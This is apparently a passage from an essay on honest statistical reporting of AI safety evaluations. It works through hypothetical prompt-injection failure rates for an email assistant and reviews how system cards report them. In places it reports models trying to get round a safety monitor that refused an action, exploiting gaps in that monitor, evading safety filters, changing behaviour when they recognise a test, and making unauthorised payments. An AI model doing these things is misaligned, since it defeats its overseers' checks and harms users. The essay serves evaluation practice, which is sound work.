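| Thinking tokens | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 256,000 |
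|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 2,000 emails | 320 | 155 | 77 | 41 | 25 |
| Failure rate | 16% | 7.75% | 3.85% | 2.05% | 1.25% |

The best-fitting power law with a floor is 0.5% + 15.5%·x^(−0.55), where x is in thousands of tokens. The 95% profile interval for the floor runs from 0 to 1.3%. The best power law without a floor, 15.7%·x^(−0.49), fits slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

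### Four grades of claim

The company can make four kinds of claim about these results, and each needs more evidence than the one above it in the table.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Model wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers observed | Counts, a description of the attack, the grader's error rate | "At 256,000 tokens, the assistant obeyed 25 of 2,000 hidden instructions (1.25%, 95% interval 0.8% to 1.8%)." |
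| What holds between tested levels | Results on both sides from the same set-up, ideally with a spot check in between | "At 32,000 tokens, which we did not test, we expect a failure rate near 3%." |
| What a formula forecasts | The formula, the distance from the data, its record on held-out levels | "A power law with a floor forecasts 0.8% at 1 million tokens, four times our longest thinking time. Without the floor, the forecast is 0.5%." |
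| What happens in the limit | A reason that comes from the system's design | "Our results are compatible with any floor from 0 to 1.3%. We do not claim that the rate tends to zero." |

The choice of formula hardly matters between tested levels. At 32,000 tokens, the fit with a floor gives a failure rate of 2.8% and the fit without one gives 2.9%. The bigger risk is a sudden break, like the collapse in robust accuracy that Wong and colleagues found. If either fit is right, a spot check of 500 emails at 32,000 tokens should produce about 14 failures, and a count near that would rule out such a collapse.

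The company can't treat the fitted floor of 0.5% as a fact either, because the interval includes zero.

### Measurements, ranges and forecasts

In September 2026, Singh and Singh proposed a reporting standard for tests with repeated attempts. If testers want to report success within k attempts, they should make at least k attempts at each case and report the result directly. If they want to go beyond the number of attempts they made, they should report three things:

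- exactly what they are estimating, and how they sampled;
- the range of values compatible with the data, or a confidence interval that allows for the limited number of cases;
- each forecast from a formula, labelled as depending on that formula, with its record on results left out of the fit.

They also ask testers to keep a record of the whole set-up, including the prompt, the token limit and the scoring program.

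Suppose an automated attacker has practised on the company's assistant. It then makes 50 independent attempts in each of 100 scenarios, with the assistant thinking for 256,000 tokens, and succeeds at least once in 31 of them. The 95% interval for the share of scenarios in which all 50 attempts fail is 59% to 78%. The company wants to know what would happen within 500 attempts per scenario.

Singh and Singh give a simple interval for this that needs no assumption about how difficulty varies between scenarios. If a and b are the ends of the interval after n attempts, the unbroken share after N attempts lies between:

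a^(N/n) and b

The upper end holds because further attempts can't repair a broken scenario. The lower end assumes that all scenarios are equally hard, so 500 attempts amount to ten rounds of 50, each leaving the same fraction of the remaining scenarios unbroken. If some scenarios are harder than others, the fraction left unbroken can only be higher. Here 0.59^10 is about 0.5%, so between about 0.5% and 78% of scenarios would remain unbroken after 500 attempts.

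| Kind of statement | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Measured, within 50 attempts | 31% |
| Compatible range, within 500 attempts | 22% to 99.5% |
| Forecast from a Beta distribution with α = 0.3, within 500 attempts | 65% |

A reader who saw only the 65% couldn't tell how much of it came from the Beta distribution. The range could be narrower if the company used the number of successes in each scenario, not just whether there were any.

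Singh and Singh allow forecasts but want evidence that the formula predicts well. A fitted Beta distribution did not predict well on their maths problems.

The same separation works for thinking time, but the range needs an extra assumption. Giving an attacker more attempts can never lower the chance that at least one succeeds, whereas longer thinking sometimes raises the failure rate. Without any assumption, the five results put no limit on the rate at 1 million tokens. If the company assumes that longer thinking never raises the failure rate, the rate there should be between 0 and 1.8%, and the company should state that assumption next to the range.

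### What system cards report now

Developers describe new models and their safety tests in documents called system cards. Early in 2026, VentureBeat compared what three developers disclosed about prompt injection. Anthropic broke down attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 by type of task, by number of attempts (from 1 to 200), and with and without safeguards. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google gave only relative improvements for Gemini 3.

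Results for Opus 4.6 varied greatly by setting. In a restricted coding task, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

OpenAI has since moved closer to this practice. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how the defence's success changes with the number of attempts an attacker makes, and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. It also gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of training.

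Both companies now report results within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for Astra. The comparison is inexact because the sets of attacks differ slightly and the companies had different safeguards switched on.

Anthropic's September card gives both the share of successful attempts and the number of scenarios with at least one success. But the prompt-injection tables have no confidence intervals or grader error rates. The best score in each column is in bold, with a caption stating that this ignores the margin of error, so the formatting draws attention to differences that may be due to chance.

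A report of zero failures should also give the number of trials, so that readers don't have to work it out. In one test, OpenAI checked whether a model tried to get round a safety monitor that had just refused an action. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, did so in 5% of runs, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in the monitor's set-up. Astra never tried. OpenAI rightly warns that seeing no failures in such tests "does not establish that the model will respect every restriction", but the discussion does not give the number of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 0.3% implies at least 286 runs. If OpenAI ran Astra as often, and the runs were independent, the upper bound on Astra's rate is about 1%.

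The number of attempts is also a crude measure of an attacker's effort, because one attempt may take far more computing power than another. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose plotting risk against the total computing power the attacker uses. They tested ten models with three kinds of attack. Larger models held up better against an attack that uses a model's internal calculations and takes a lot of computing power, but size made little difference against attacks that fill in a template and take little. Reporting only the first kind would overstate how much a model's size protects it from attackers who can use templates instead.

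A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, looks at Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much. If it made the model more careful, failure rates from similar tests will be too low, and confidence intervals do not account for this error.

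### One result, written twice

The company's first draft of an abstract overclaims:

> Longer thinking solves prompt injection. Our email assistant's failure rate follows a power law, falling from 16% to about 1% with no sign of a plateau. The rate therefore tends to zero, and customers can reach any level of safety by allowing more thinking time. The assistant is robust to state-of-the-art attacks.

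The corrected version uses the same results, with a check of the grader that the first draft left out:

> We tested how often an email assistant obeys instructions hidden in emails. With one attack attempt per email, it obeyed 320 of 2,000 at 1,000 tokens of thinking and 25 of 2,000 at 256,000 tokens (1.25%, 95% interval 0.8% to 1.8%). At 256,000 tokens, an automated attacker that had practised on the assistant succeeded within 50 attempts in 31 of 100 scenarios. Reviewers confirmed 21 of the 25 failures. They found no missed failures in 500 randomly chosen passes, which allows for misses in up to 0.6% of passes. A power law with a floor, fitted to results at five thinking times, puts the floor at 0.5% (95% interval 0 to 1.3%). It forecasts a failure rate of 0.8% at 1 million tokens, while a power law without a floor forecasts 0.5%. We make no claim about longer thinking times.

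| First draft | Correction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "solves prompt injection" | Names the test and gives the counts | The assistant still failed 25 times |
| "to about 1%" | 1.25%, with an interval | The true rate on such emails could be 1.8% |
| "follows a power law" with "no sign of a plateau" | Gives the fitted floor and its interval | Curves with floors up to 1.3% also fit |
| "tends to zero" | Forecasts one level, with two formulas | No count can show that a rate tends to zero |
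| "any level of safety" | Deleted | Even without a floor, reaching 0.1% would take about 32 million tokens per email, 125 times the longest thinking time tested |
| "robust to state-of-the-art attacks" | Describes the attacker and its 50 attempts | It broke almost a third of the scenarios |
| No mention of the grader | Reports both human checks | Four of the 25 failures were false alarms |

The false alarms also affect the floor. Four in 2,000 is 0.2%, so if that rate is the same at every thinking time, false alarms account for 0.2 of the fitted floor's 0.5 percentage points.

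The corrected abstract is more than twice as long as the original. If it has to be shorter, the forecasts can be cut first, because readers need them less than the counts or the attacker's budget.

### Objections to cautious reporting

Decision-makers often need a number for a level that nobody has tested. For example, the company may plan to sell the assistant with 1 million tokens of thinking and require a failure rate below 1%. A cautious report can still include forecasts for that level, and several are more useful than one, because a single forecast of 0.8% would hide how much the result depends on the formula. The curve with no floor gives 0.5%, the best fit gives 0.8%, and the curve with a floor of 1.3% gives about 1.5%. All three are below 2% and above 0.1%, so the choice of formula wouldn't matter for either of those targets. It does matter for a target of 1%, so the company should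 run the test at 1 million tokens or plan for 1.5%.

Another complaint is that careful wording is wasted because people drop the caveats when they summarise the results. This does happen, sometimes within the same company. The introduction to OpenAI's system card says that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, then refers readers to the limits of the tests, including the model's awareness of being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a web page with nearly the same text, leaves out the reference to those limits. It also calls Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" without giving a rate or a number of attempts.

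OpenAI similarly advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer failures on its hardest direct prompt-injection benchmark. Direct attacks come from the user, and the model's failure rate on them was already only about 0.05%, compared with 3.77% for instructions hidden in material that the model reads, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The article also includes the most important caveat, that these percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's tests and not the chance of a breach in real use.

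Caveats seem most likely to be kept in summaries if they are short and next to the number. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, reduced a 319-page card to a few headline figures but still printed "200 attempts/scenario" under Fable 5's attack success rate of 0.41% in coding. However, it did not explain how much that rate depended on the attacker and set-up, and Anthropic's September figures for the same model were many times higher.

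Executive summaries need this care most because many people read nothing else. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 reports that the model tried to get around safety filters and similar controls in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". It doesn't give the number of completions monitored. If there were 100 million, almost 10,000 could have involved such attempts.

Too much hedging can also hide real progress. On workplace tasks designed to tempt a model into mistakes, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of cases, and Astra did so in 3.4%. On OpenAI's own tests with hidden instructions, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. These are large improvements, and describing them as tentatively as a long-range forecast would mislead readers. A report comparing two models on the same test needs to include a margin of error and describe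 the test, but it can state plainly which model did better. It should hedge claims about other attackers, other tasks and untested levels.

Finally, a report can exaggerate the danger if it gives only the worst case. In the workplace tests, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases when OpenAI left out its confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user for approval. With the policy, which users get by default, the rate was 7.4%. OpenAI rightly reports both rates, though even the lower one comes from deliberately difficult tasks.

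The email company can do the same by adding an estimate for ordinary use. If one email in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction, and 1.25% of those instructions work, the assistant fails on about one email in 800,000. That figure helps a customer decide whether to buy the product. A customer with determined enemies can use the 31% to judge what those enemies could do.

### Forecasts registered in advance

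A forecast is more convincing if the testers register it before they run the larger test, which means publishing a dated copy somewhere they can't change it. Otherwise, they can try several formulas after seeing the result and report the one that happens to fit, or quietly drop a forecast that failed. The copy should specify the version of the model, the test cases, the attacker, the grader, the number of trials, the formula and the range of results that would count as a success.

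Suppose the company had registered a forecast after testing the four shorter thinking times. A plain power law would have predicted 19 failures in 2,000 emails at 256,000 tokens, with a 95% range of about 9 to 30. A count of 25 would have fallen within that range, but a power law with a floor of 1% would have predicted about 30, which is about as close to 25. The company would have learned that the failure rate kept falling roughly as expected, but almost nothing about whether the rate has a floor.

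A useful registration therefore includes a rival forecast and a test large enough to tell the two apart. At 1 million tokens, the curve without a floor predicts a failure rate of 0.54%, and the curve with a 0.5% floor predicts 0.84%. In 2,000 emails, that is 11 failures against 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In about 5,000 emails, the predictions are 27 and 42 failures, and the company would have roughly an 80% chance of rejecting the no-floor curve if the curve with the floor were right. This calculation treats both curves as exact, so the real test should be somewhat larger.

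Developers already do some things similar to registration. VentureBeat describes a 2026 report in which Anthropic listed conditions that would overturn its conclusions about the risk of sabotage by its models. One was a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can finish a suspicious side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6 scored 18%. Because Anthropic wrote down the threshold in advance, it couldn't easily explain away a score of 65% if a later model got one.

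Before release, OpenAI simulated the use of Astra on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra drew about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol on matched tasks. OpenAI can compare this result with the flags from real use, as Williams and colleagues did for earlier models. It cautions that the result is more informative about use inside the company than outside. To register the result as a prediction, OpenAI would have to specify whether it covers internal or external use.

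The report also has to keep the original forecast visible. OpenAI follows good practice by keeping a dated log of changes to the Astra card, and in September it used the log to announce that it had replaced some health scores after finding a mistake in the set-up. It is sensible to correct a measurement in this way, but replacing a forecast that turned out to be wrong would remove the evidence that it had failed.

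Developers have the best access to their models, but they also gain from a good result, so someone else should check it. An outside evaluator could hold the registered forecast and the unseen test cases, and count the failures itself. Outside checks are also useful because models now help to build the tests. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the results, though it did not consider this a significant risk in that case.

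Outside evaluators can only check what they have access to. Anthropic now requires external tests to run with its blocking filters switched on, so Gray Swan's results describe the model together with its filters and fallback models. Those results suit a forecast about the product. For a forecast about the model alone, Anthropic would have to give a trusted evaluator access without the filters, or at least publish which answers came from which model. Outside evaluators also make mistakes. Gray Swan mislabelled some runs, and a second evaluator with the raw records might have caught the error before Anthropic published the results.
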